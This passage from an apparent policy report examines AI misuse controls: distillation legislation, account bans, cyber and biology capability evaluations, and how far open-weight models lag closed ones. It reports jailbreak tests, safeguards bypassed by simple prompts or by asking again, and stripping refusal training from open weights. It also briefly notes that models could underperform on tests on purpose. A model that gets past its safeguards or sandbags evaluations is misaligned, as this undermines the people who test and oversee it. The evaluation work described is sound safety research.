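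The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, introduced in the House of Representatives in April 2026, goes further than the other bills. It would have the government assess attempts to copy closed American models and publish a list of those responsible, according to FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports it. It would also authorise sanctions and placement on the Entity List, a register of foreign organisations that need a US licence to receive controlled goods. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on 22 April. The next day the White House issued a memorandum accusing foreign entities, mostly in China, of industrial-scale copying, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026). The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) estimates that carrying out the bill would cost $35 million through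 2031.

Congress does not appear to have passed it. *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) was still urging lawmakers to do so in mid-November. A milder bill, introduced on 22 October, would have the standards agency NIST work with industry to define distillation attacks and write voluntary standards for stopping them, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards*.

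Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened Chinese AI developers with sanctions in July, but as of early December the government does not appear to have sanctioned any company for distillation. On 24 November, it added a Singaporean subsidiary of Alibaba to the Entity List over the suspected diversion of chips to China (*U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist*, 2026).

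A company cannot escape sanctions by opening new accounts, as it can with a ban. A provider may close an account on reasonable suspicion, but sanctions that cut a company off from American goods should rest on evidence that outsiders can test. Most of the evidence so far is in the providers' own records. A law would also have to distinguish fraudulent mass copying from ordinary research that uses a few thousand answers. Otherwise it could punish academics for a practice that American developers use too.

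### Whom a ban deters

A ban works partly by making the user pay for a new account. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a replacement account costs $50, including a phone number and a payment card, and lasts a week before the provider closes it. A scammer who earns $40 a week from each account loses money and stops. A state laboratory that needs 1,000 accounts pays $50,000 a week, or $2.6 million a year, which is small compared with the hundreds of millions of dollars that a leading model can cost. If stricter checks raised the price to $500 per account, they would stop many more scammers, but the laboratory might still be willing to pay $26 million a year.

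The laboratory can also assign staff to the job, and it may have the backing of a government that can issue genuine documents or protect its employees from foreign police. The scientists on the life-sciences platform had an operator who did this work for them, so they hardly needed to respond to the ban. Small offenders can avoid this work too if they steal a key, as the ShinyHunters affiliates did, or share a reseller's accounts with larger customers, as the studio behind the fake dating apps did through Chinese resellers.

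Alibaba sells goods and cloud services abroad, so sanctions could hurt it far more than any number of closed accounts. A military research institute has no foreign customers to lose and may already be under sanctions. It would be least affected by either sanctions or account closures.

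## What capability evaluations measure

How much harm a ban prevents depends on what the banned user could have done with the model. Threat reports describe only what people have already tried, mostly with older models, so companies and government institutes also test new models, often before release.

Evaluators measure what a model can do without restrictions (its capability), how much it helps a particular person (uplift), and how well its safeguards hold when someone tries to get forbidden help. These results can differ widely for the same model. For example, a model that writes a flawless laboratory protocol has high capability but gives little uplift to a novice who cannot carry it out.

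| Question | Who does the task | Safeguards | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | The model, usually with software tools | Off, as far as possible | Other models, or the time an expert needs |
| Uplift | People using the model | Usually off | Similar people without the model |
| Safeguards | Testers who ask for forbidden help | On, as customers meet them | Other models, or the same model with a jailbreak |

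### Why testers change the settings

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) compares a Chinese open-weight model with several American ones. CAISI tested the American models' capabilities on versions without system-level safeguards, such as the classifiers that run alongside the model. If the classifiers had been on, CAISI could not have distinguished a model that is unable to write an exploit from one whose provider blocks the attempt. It tested safeguards on the versions that the public gets, since a test without the classifiers would have missed a large part of what protects the public.

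CAISI did not remove the models' refusal training in either setting. Its capability scores may therefore be somewhat too low, especially for an open-weight model, whose users can remove that training.

For one safeguard test, CAISI wrote 30 openly malicious requests. It sent them to each model first as they were and then with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. GLM-5.2 refused most of them both times. But when CAISI gave it ten tasks that involved developing an exploit step by step, without a stated malicious purpose, it never refused. A tester who used only the first set would have thought the safeguards much better than they are.

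CAISI also graded how much relevant detail the answers contained, which a count of refusals doesn't measure. The jailbreaks often made GLM-5.2's answers less detailed, so an attacker who gets past a refusal may still get poor help.

Refusal rates, like the block rates described earlier, understate the risk from attackers who keep trying. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of the requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker would have about a 50% chance of getting through at least once in eight attempts. Usage monitoring could catch the attacker before then, but the refusal rate does not measure that.

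### Hacking tests, from single skills to whole networks

The simplest cyber tests are capture-the-flag tasks. The tester hides a short piece of text, the flag, in a vulnerable system, and the model has to exploit a weakness to retrieve it. Each task tests a narrow skill, and software can score the result immediately. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, by one of the institute's researchers, explains that this suits AISI because it often has only a short time with a model before release.

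AISI also uses such tasks to measure how long a task a model can complete alone. It estimates how long each task would take a human expert, then finds the length at which the model succeeds 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 this was 16 minutes, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. In February 2026 AISI estimated that the figure for the best models had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that pace, it would take about two years to go from 16 minutes to eight and a half hours. Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, was far ahead of the trend. It succeeded on every attempt at the six tasks that take experts eight hours or more.

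Exploit benchmarks test one stage of an attack in more depth. ExploitBench uses 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes it, and tries to build the most powerful exploit it can. It earns points for up to 16 achievements, from crashing the program to running arbitrary code. In CAISI's July results, Mythos Preview earned 57% of the points, GPT-5.5 41% and GLM-5.2 21%. Because the model gets the patch and does not have to discover the flaw, the benchmark is most relevant to attacks on people who have not yet installed an update.

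To combine different benchmarks, CAISI uses a method designed for comparing students who sit different exams. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the model solves the task with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI then finds the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit the results. On its published scale, a lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. If one model solves a task half the time, a model 400 points ahead should solve it about 91% of the time. The formula assumes the tasks all draw on the same ability, so a model with one exceptional and dangerous skill could still get an ordinary overall score. CAISI reduces this problem by calculating a separate score for hacking.

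Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* points out that real attackers have to combine many skills, and that models that do well on separate tasks often fail when they have to put those tasks in order or recover from their own mistakes. A model that got each step right 95% of the time would complete only about one in five 32-step attacks if it couldn't retry failed steps.

AISI builds ranges, which are simulated networks. One of them, The Last Ones, is a corporate network that takes 32 steps to capture, from first exploration to full control. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6. The network had no active defenders, and the model was not penalised for setting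 off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access, but could not say how it would do against good defences.

### Zero Energy

AISI then spent five months building a harder range called Zero Energy, and expected no model released in 2026 to solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The network belongs to a fictional company that does sensitive research. It has separate corporate, management and research sections, encrypted or signed internal traffic, a dedicated computer for administrators, and software on each machine that looks for malicious activity. Unlike The Last Ones, Zero Energy has no deliberate route to its target. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design and found no complete route, according to Diario TI's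 *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*.

Each model started on an attacker's computer without a password for the company's systems. Its goal was to obtain the scrambled form of the research administrator's password, which would give it control of the research section. AISI gave it no other guidance.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
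| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The Astra models formed hypotheses, tested them and built their own tools. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges.

Several conditions made the task easier than a real attack. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards. Nobody was watching the network or responding to alerts, and one of Windows' protections for stored passwords was off because it did not work well in the simulation. A misconfigured router also let the models fake connections from inside the network and reach protected machines without breaking in first. AISI describes this as starting from "assumed compromise", in a statement quoted in Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest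 cybersecurity simulation*. The runs therefore measured what a model can do once it is inside the network. AISI plans to test starting from both inside and outside in the next version.

Other conditions made the task harder for the models, which had no internet access or human help. AISI thinks better tools or a larger budget could improve their results. Because they succeeded in all 12 attempts, a true success rate below about 78% is unlikely, but that estimate applies only to this network.

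Peter Haigh of the NCSC warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation or evade a capable security team. But Haigh also thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks by themselves. Infosecurity Magazine notes that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. Zero Energy is therefore strong evidence that a model can do expert hacking alone, but much weaker evidence about how often real attacks would succeed.

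Irregular, a security company, tests models on real software and hardware. According to its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14%, 15% and 17%. Neither solved a challenge in the top difficulty grade. Since Astra did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, the grades are only a rough guide to how difficult a challenge is for a model.

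### Biology tests on paper and in conversation

A model can attack a simulated network by itself, but in biology a person usually has to do the physical work, which knowledge tests do not cover. The best known of these tests, the Virology Capabilities Test, has 322 questions about diagnosing and fixing failed laboratory experiments. Leading experts averaged 22% on the portions they took, while recent models scored 55% to 61%, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. The questions describe the problem clearly and in technical language, but a novice in a laboratory may not know which details matter, or that anything has gone wrong.

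In expert red-teaming, specialists question the model as an attacker might, looking for dangerous help that prepared questions would not reveal. David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, tested a chatbot that described how to make a known pathogen resistant to treatment and identified a weakness in a large transit system. Its answers included steps he had not asked for. The company later added safeguards, but Relman thought them insufficient, according to SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026). Google, OpenAI and Anthropic replied that such answers reflect public information and do not enable real-world harm.

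Experts who red-team a model can judge whether its answers are plausible, but not whether a novice could have found and used the same information without it. Testing that requires comparing people who have the model with people who don't.

### Trials with novices

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices who could use several AI models with novices who had only the internet. The 57 participants worked at computers on eight sets of biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). According to the essay *Novice Uplift?*, accuracy was only about 5% without the models and about 17% with them. The multiple of 4.16 comes from a statistical model, so it does not equal the ratio of these percentages.

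The models often performed better alone than when novices used them, which suggests that the participants did not know how to get the best results from them. The provider's safeguards barely hindered the participants, nearly 90% of whom said they had little difficulty getting information that could also be used for a weapon.

The non-profit Active Site tested whether such help carries over to a real laboratory. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups. Both groups could use the internet, and one could also use the leading models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers off. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants had 39 four-hour sessions to complete five tasks without human help.

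The trial's three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus of the kind used in gene therapy. Together they model how a laboratory makes a virus from its genetic sequence. The people who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

| Result | With AI models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
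| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Succeeded at growing cells, among those who attended regularly | 79.7% | 62.5% |

Only the last difference was statistically significant. The models did not help people finish the whole sequence, but there were signs of smaller benefits. Participants with models grew cells successfully about six days sooner, and a larger share of them reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that the models made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean the models made success less likely, to 2.62.

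So few people finished that the main comparison could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The trial is good evidence against a very large effect from the models of mid-2025, but not against a moderate one.

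One explanation for the result is that laboratory work takes manual skills that text cannot teach. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model. But the models also often suggested wrong DNA sequences and materials for the assembly task. An analysis of the participants' chats by RAND and SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, found frequent incorrect advice, according to a November 2026 summary in Homeland Security Newswire. These errors make the trial less reassuring, because better models can give correct advice even if users still lack manual skill.

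The trial also tested only novices. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that people with some university biology training may gain more than novices, because they ask more precise questions and can judge the answers. A trial with such people would be harder to run. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models and had a researcher on the Active Site trial, notes that teams of experts are hard to recruit and success at new research is hard to define.

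The trial was also slow. It took a team of four more than a year and cost $1.9 million, and companies launched four new frontier models while it ran. METR therefore proposes a separate series of trials, perhaps two a year, to check whether the faster tests that companies run before each release are a good guide.

### When a low score misleads

A failed test shows only that a particular set-up failed. In April, Mythos Preview failed to complete AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial equipment. It got stuck in the office part of the network, so the result revealed little about its ability to attack industrial systems. A few weeks later, a newer version of the same model completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts.

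The way people use a model can matter as much as the model itself. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) describes a RAND study that gave people chatbots from August 2025 and eight hours to solve hacking tasks. The chatbots produced no statistically significant uplift, and hardly anyone solved the harder tasks. In 2026 the researchers gave the same tasks to Claude Code, a tool that lets the model run commands itself. With simple instructions and almost no human help, it solved each of them in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. Within a year, the first result badly understated what people could do with AI.

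Rare successes are also easy to miss. A model that succeeds in 5% of attempts has a 60% chance of failing ten in a row. A tester might then report that the model cannot do the task, but an attacker who makes 50 attempts would probably succeed at least once if no defender intervenes.

A model might also do badly on a test on purpose. Bengio and colleagues warn that models have become better at distinguishing tests from real use, so a model could in principle hide an ability and use it later. Testers can look for signs of this in the model's written reasoning, or check whether its score jumps after a little extra training. Neither check is conclusive, because the written reasoning may not include the motive and the training may not bring out the ability.

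### When a high score misleads

Tests also become too easy. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on OpenAI's run of ExploitBench but only 39% on a version rebuilt with vulnerabilities from the previous three months, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. The newer vulnerabilities may be harder, or the model may have seen discussions of the older ones during training. Either way, the first score no longer distinguishes a strong model from a stronger one. On Zero Energy, GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from July, had no successes, but by November both Astra models succeeded in every completed run. A count of completed steps, as in The Last Ones, is more useful for early warning than a pass-or-fail result.

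Sperisen and colleagues noticed another source of error when a model found a target that a different model had already partly broken into, and used the earlier model's progress to save time. If testers do not reset the target between runs, they may credit the later model with the earlier one's work.

Even when a high score is accurate, the model may add little danger if other models are just as capable, as Anthropic argued about the Fable 5 bypass. For this reason, Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares its new open-weight model, Beam, with a baseline of Kimi K3, which was already available, in a small biology trial. The trial involved no laboratory work and found no statistically significant advantage for Beam. This is the right comparison for judging how much danger another release would add, although a small trial can easily miss a difference.

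But the choice of baseline can hide a gradual increase. If each of five successive models made a novice 1.2 times as effective as the one before, each developer could report a small increase, yet the fifth would make the novice about 2.5 times as effective as at the start. Testers should also compare each model with a fixed baseline, such as a search engine without AI.

Some critics of biological risk claims have argued that a chatbot only repeats what a search engine can find. Jasper Götting of SecureBio disagrees, saying in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* that there is a stark difference between getting one complete answer and "trying and probably failing to search for the pieces yourself". The trials give each side some support. Models helped far more than the internet alone in tasks done on a computer, but in the laboratory the advantage had mostly disappeared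 by the time people had to finish the whole sequence.

### From uplift to harm

Even a precise estimate of uplift does not measure harm. Active Site gave its participants a fully equipped laboratory and the materials they needed. A real attacker would have to obtain these without attracting attention, then produce a dangerous pathogen and release it. The yearly risk in Clymer and colleagues' formula, described earlier, also depends on how many people try and how much damage each success does, and a laboratory trial measures neither.

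The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports how experts and skilled forecasters would interpret a much larger effect in a future repeat of the Active Site trial. If models made novices five times as successful, they would expect human-caused outbreaks to become about twice as likely. This estimate is a judgement, and the same forecasters had overestimated the uplift in the original trial, as had most experts. But even a doubling would be serious because a single outbreak could kill millions of people.

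### Using the results to choose restrictions

Zero Energy did not stop anyone from hacking a company. An evaluation prevents misuse only if someone acts on the result, for example by adding a classifier, limiting access to vetted users or repairing the systems an attacker would target. A later section covers how companies and governments make these decisions.

Evaluations are still useful for showing where a restriction would help. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 suggest that safeguards need to cover long exploit-writing tasks that look neutral, as well as openly malicious requests. The Active Site trial suggests that, for the models of 2025, help with growing cells was more useful to novices than help with assembling DNA. If newer models give correct DNA designs, providers will have more reason to restrict that help. With results for each step, a provider could block the few kinds of help most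 useful to an attacker and leave the rest of biology open to students and scientists.

Classifiers can take months to develop, so METR argues that companies should have them ready before a trial shows that they are needed. It also notes that companies can combine slow, thorough trials with fast releases only if they can tighten safeguards later, which they can't do once a model's weights are public.

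## Open-weight models and how long a provider's lead lasts

The third premise of the argument for provider rules is that dangerous capability is not available elsewhere. Whether this is true depends on how close open-weight models are to closed ones. In 2026, testers mostly put the best open-weight models four to eight months behind the best closed ones. A provider's rules can therefore delay some misuse, but the delay helps only if somebody uses it to prepare.

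### What a developer gives up by releasing the weights

Z.ai, the Chinese company behind the GLM models, can monitor and ban customers of its online service, but not people who downloaded GLM-5.3. It could release a safer version, but an attacker would keep using the old one.

Attackers who have the weights can also weaken the model's refusals while keeping most of its ability. Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* that Anthropic's researchers made an altered copy of GLM-5.3 that still performed most of its normal tasks.

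Many attackers would not need an altered copy. When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026, it held the weights back for two weeks to test and strengthen the model's safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Simple techniques still got past the safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). The researchers work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, but other testers have also seen few refusals. GLM-5.3 refused none of the 13 attack scenarios Irregular gave it, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). The earlier GLM-5.2 refused none of CAISI's ten exploit-development tasks. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, but AISI got around this by asking again.

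### How far behind the open models are

Testers measure the lag by finding the closed model that performs about as well as a new open one and comparing their release dates. AISI did this with 70 short hacking tasks, allowing five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older. In The Last Ones, AISI's simulated corporate network, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months before it. For models released between January and September 2025, AISI had found lags of six to ten months.

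AISI summarises the current lag as four to seven months, but this understates the lag on long attacks for DeepSeek. In The Last Ones, DeepSeek's V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not among the best closed models at hacking.

CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in hacking, software engineering, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It found the model about level with GPT-5, which was eight months old. The research group Epoch AI describes its separate index for hacking in *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*. The index combines about fifteen benchmarks, mostly on building exploits. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that GLM-5.3 scores where the best closed models stood six to seven months earlier. On its general index, Epoch AI finds that open-weight models have lagged by an average of four months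 since January 2026, compared with three in an earlier analysis.

| Tester | Open-weight model | What the test covered | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Short hacking tasks | 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Simulated network | Almost 7 months |
| AISI | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short hacking tasks | 5 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | All fields tested | 6 months |
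| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | All fields tested | 8 months |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Best open model at each date | General ability | 4 months on average |

### Why the estimates differ

The choice of tasks explains much of the spread in estimated lags. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 matched a December model overall but a February model at hacking, so the same tester measured two different lags for one model. In AISI's tests, open models lagged further behind on long attacks than on short tasks, perhaps because they are worse at planning over many steps. AISI treats that comparison as weaker evidence because it rests on only a few simulated networks.

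The measured lead also depends on whether the tests are public or private. On the benchmarks DeepSeek picked for its own report, V4 looked about as good as closed models that were only two months old. It did worse on tests the report left out, including an unpublished one that CAISI built.

CAISI's method is open to reasonable objections. Outsiders can't check a private test, and CAISI belongs to a government that wants American AI to stay ahead. The method also gives each of the five fields equal weight. For DeepSeek V4, CAISI measured abstract reasoning and hacking with a single new benchmark each, and estimated the hacking score from a sample of the tasks. On the three mathematics tests, V4 scored 96% to 97% and GPT-5.5 scored 96% to 100%. Equally defensible weights could have produced a shorter lag.

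CAISI's eight-month figure is a better guide to DeepSeek's lag in general ability than DeepSeek's own figure of two months. CAISI used a private test, which is valuable because a developer may have trained its model on material from public ones. CAISI also chose its benchmarks before it saw the results, whereas DeepSeek could choose which results to publish. However, the eight-month figure should not be used as an estimate of DeepSeek's lag at hacking.

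Familiar test material can distort hacking scores as well. Irregular asked GLM-5.3 to find flaws planted in open-source code. In about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined, the model had reconstructed code from memory, according to Help Net Security. It could sometimes spot the planted flaw by comparing the test code with the version it remembered. Closed models do this too, so the distortion could make the lag look either shorter or longer than it is.

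A lag in months also doesn't show how large the difference in ability is. yaroslavvb (2026) notes in *How far behind is open-source AI?* that GLM-5.2 scored 51 on one general index, which a closed model had reached 3.4 months earlier. By then, the best closed model scored 60. In CAISI's May results, GPT-5.5 scored 460 points higher than DeepSeek V4. By CAISI's formula, if V4 solved a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93% of the time.

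The joint British and American test of Moonshot's Kimi K3 shows such a difference. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 reached step 17 of the 32 steps in The Last Ones on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. On the browser flaws in ExploitBench, K3 earned 32% of the points and GLM-5.2 earned 24%, slightly more than in CAISI's own July report. But K3 never ran its own code on the target, which the best American models did in 20 of 41 tasks on average, so it would be of little use to an attacker who needs a finished exploit.

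### The Vals comparison and the price of an attempt

In November 2026, the testing company Vals used two simulated company networks to compare DeepSeek with a model that OpenAI offers only to vetted security professionals. The OpenAI model completed 81% of the tasks on average and DeepSeek 73%, according to K-News' *DeepSeek почти сравнялась с секретной моделью OpenAI в тестах на кибервзлом* (2026). Kimi K3.1 Pro completed 63% and GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller version of GLM-5.3, only 20%, so the spread among the open-weight models was much larger than the gap between DeepSeek and the OpenAI model.

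The gap between the two leaders was wider on the harder scenario than on average. In that scenario, the models had to break into one company's network to reach another's. The OpenAI model met 27 of the 31 objectives and DeepSeek met 21, according to Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*. If Vals gave both scenarios equal weight, DeepSeek must have been slightly ahead in the easier one, with about 78% to the OpenAI model's 75%.

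Mediafax identifies the OpenAI model as GPT-6 Sol. OpenAI has since begun offering the more specialised GPT-6 Cyber to selected customers, and its GPT-6 Astra and 6.2 Astra models have captured AISI's hardest simulated network. DeepSeek's result therefore shows that it is close to a good restricted model, but not necessarily to the best one.

The same caution applies to a test by the Israeli company A Security. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test*, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the flaws planted in web applications, more than any of five closed models from Google, xAI and OpenAI. The five included no Anthropic models, and the OpenAI model that the magazine names, GPT-5.6 Sol, dates from July.

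The open models were also much cheaper. AISI calculated that, at advertised prices, one long attempt on its simulated network cost roughly $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. On tasks that Opus 4.5 and V4-Pro both always solved, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and V4-Pro cost $0.28. In the Vals test, an attack cost $17 to $46 with GPT-6 Sol and $2 to $3 with DeepSeek.

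Low prices can partly make up for lower ability. For the cost of one Opus attempt, an attacker could make 71 attempts with V4-Pro. If each had an independent 2% chance of success, there would be a 76% chance that at least one succeeded. But repetition doesn't help a model that always gets stuck at the same step, and 71 attempts on a real company would give its defenders many more chances to notice.

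### From Mythos Preview to GLM-5.3

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. The company said it was the first model that could build sophisticated exploits from start to finish without human help. Anthropic gave it only to selected defenders through Project Glasswing.

Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, succeeding in three of ten attempts. By July, about three months later, Kimi K3 from the open-weight developer Moonshot had also completed it, but far less reliably, in one of ten attempts. A later version of Mythos Preview had by then succeeded in six of ten, according to AISI. Moonshot planned to release Kimi K3's weights by 27 July.

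GLM-5.3 followed in August. In Anthropic's run of ExploitBench, it produced 50 complete exploits in 410 attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 56, a difference that could be due to chance. Z.ai published the weights about two weeks after the announcement, so anyone could download a model of roughly this ability between four and five months after Mythos Preview appeared.

The match applies to one stage of an attack, since ExploitBench gives the model a known flaw to exploit. The result may also depend on the test set-up. Mythos Preview built a full exploit in 14% of Anthropic's attempts, while the strongest American models in the joint July test ran their own code in about half the tasks. On Epoch AI's broader index, GLM-5.3 is six to seven months behind.

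The public had no equivalent closed model until Fable 5 arrived in June with strong safeguards. GLM-5.3 then gave a comparable tool with removable safeguards to people who would never have passed Anthropic's vetting.

### What defenders can do with a few months

AISI describes the lag as a window in which defenders can use the best closed models before attackers get similar abilities without the safeguards. Fasano and colleagues credit Glasswing's participants with finding more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports a spike in disclosures around the launch of Mythos Preview, with 21 organisations publishing about 1,500 serious flaws. *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* describes a similar programme, in which OpenAI trained GPT-5.6-Cyber to find unknown flaws and judge their severity.

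It is harder to say how many of these flaws the defenders would have found anyway. Mediafax reproduces a summary of a paper that compares 13 large American firms in Glasswing with 267 Chinese technology firms, which had no access. The 13 disclosed about 120% more flaws than expected. When the comparison group was 26 large firms outside China, the figure fell to about 40%. Anthropic chose the participants, which may already have been improving faster than other firms.

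A software flaw remains dangerous until users install the fix. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an open model arrives five months after a closed one. Defenders with early access need one month to find a flaw and another to publish a fix, which leaves three months for installing it. If half of the remaining computers install the fix each month, 12.5% are still exposed when the open model arrives. Power stations and factories update their machines more slowly. If half of those machines get the fix each year, 84% are still exposed. A lead of eight months would reduce these figures to 1.6% and 71%.

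The programmer jyn makes the same point about Glasswing and Daybreak in *a year to fix security*. Updating critical systems often requires an in-person visit or careful staging to avoid an interruption. For these systems, early access to a model may be less useful than staff to install updates and money to replace old equipment.

In biology, defenders can use the time to strengthen checks on the physical materials. Companies that make DNA to order can compare each order with known dangerous sequences and find out who the customer is. This screening works regardless of which model, if any, the customer used. Screening would matter more if open models began to give novices correct DNA designs, which 2025 models often failed to do in the Active Site trial. However, a customer can look for a company that doesn't screen.

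Nobody has measured the biology lag as carefully as the cyber lag. The safety non-profit SaferAI put GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 in both fields, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than American models, but did not check whether the answers were correct.

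### When the lead is worth little

Publishing a fix to an open-source project can help attackers, because anyone can read the corrected code and work out what was wrong before users receive the update. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) had GLM-5.3 do this with Firefox. Using about $1,000 of computing power, the model built an attack that could read files and steal saved passwords when a user merely opened a web page. The attack worked against six recent releases. The months since Mythos Preview's announcement gave users no protection in this case, because each new fix revealed another flaw that attackers could exploit until users received the update. Browser makers can reduce this risk by shipping fixes sooner after publishing them.

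Each restriction on a closed model loses value as open models catch up, so a provider has to keep moving it to the abilities that only its latest models have. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) argued in June that it was no longer possible to keep powerful hacking abilities from malicious people. That was premature, because Kimi K3, which was stronger than any open model available in June, still built no full exploits in July. By the end of August, the argument was much more convincing for the abilities that GLM-5.3 had, though not for those of the newest closed models.

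A lead of a few months also matters little against an attacker who can wait. A spy agency planning an operation over two years can start preparing with an older model and finish with a better one. Criminals who do not need the best model do not have to wait. K-News, citing *WIRED*, reports that hackers often choose older models, open or closed, because they are cheaper and easier to use.

### The case for open weights

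Some people who favour open release accept that it helps attackers but think the benefits are larger. A hospital can run a downloaded model on its own computers, so no patient data goes to an outside company. A firm can adapt the model to its work and rely on it for years, since the developer cannot change or withdraw it. Researchers can examine the weights directly, which some safety research requires, including some of AISI's.

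Independence matters most to users abroad. An order like the one that shut off Fable 5 in June could not take a downloaded model away from them. A company that relies on GLM-5.3 still needs chips, but it does not need continuing permission from the US government, the Chinese government or Z.ai.

Defenders use open models too. In July, OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models, during a security test. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Hugging Face used open-weight models in its defence. One of them was GLM-5.2, according to *Chinese GLM-5.2 steals the spotlight after Hugging Face breach* (Udinmwen, 2026). A defender using an open model can show it an attacker's code without a provider's classifier mistaking the work for an attack. Open models' low prices also help small organisations that could not afford to test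 their systems with a closed model.

A new open model may add little risk where older tools are already good enough, as Claude Code was for the hacking tasks in RAND's study. A capable model also doesn't guarantee an effective attack. In June, Jason Baker of GuidePoint Security said that many of the AI-written exploits seen in real attacks weren't very good, according to the company's *China's new open source model accelerates AI hacking threat*.

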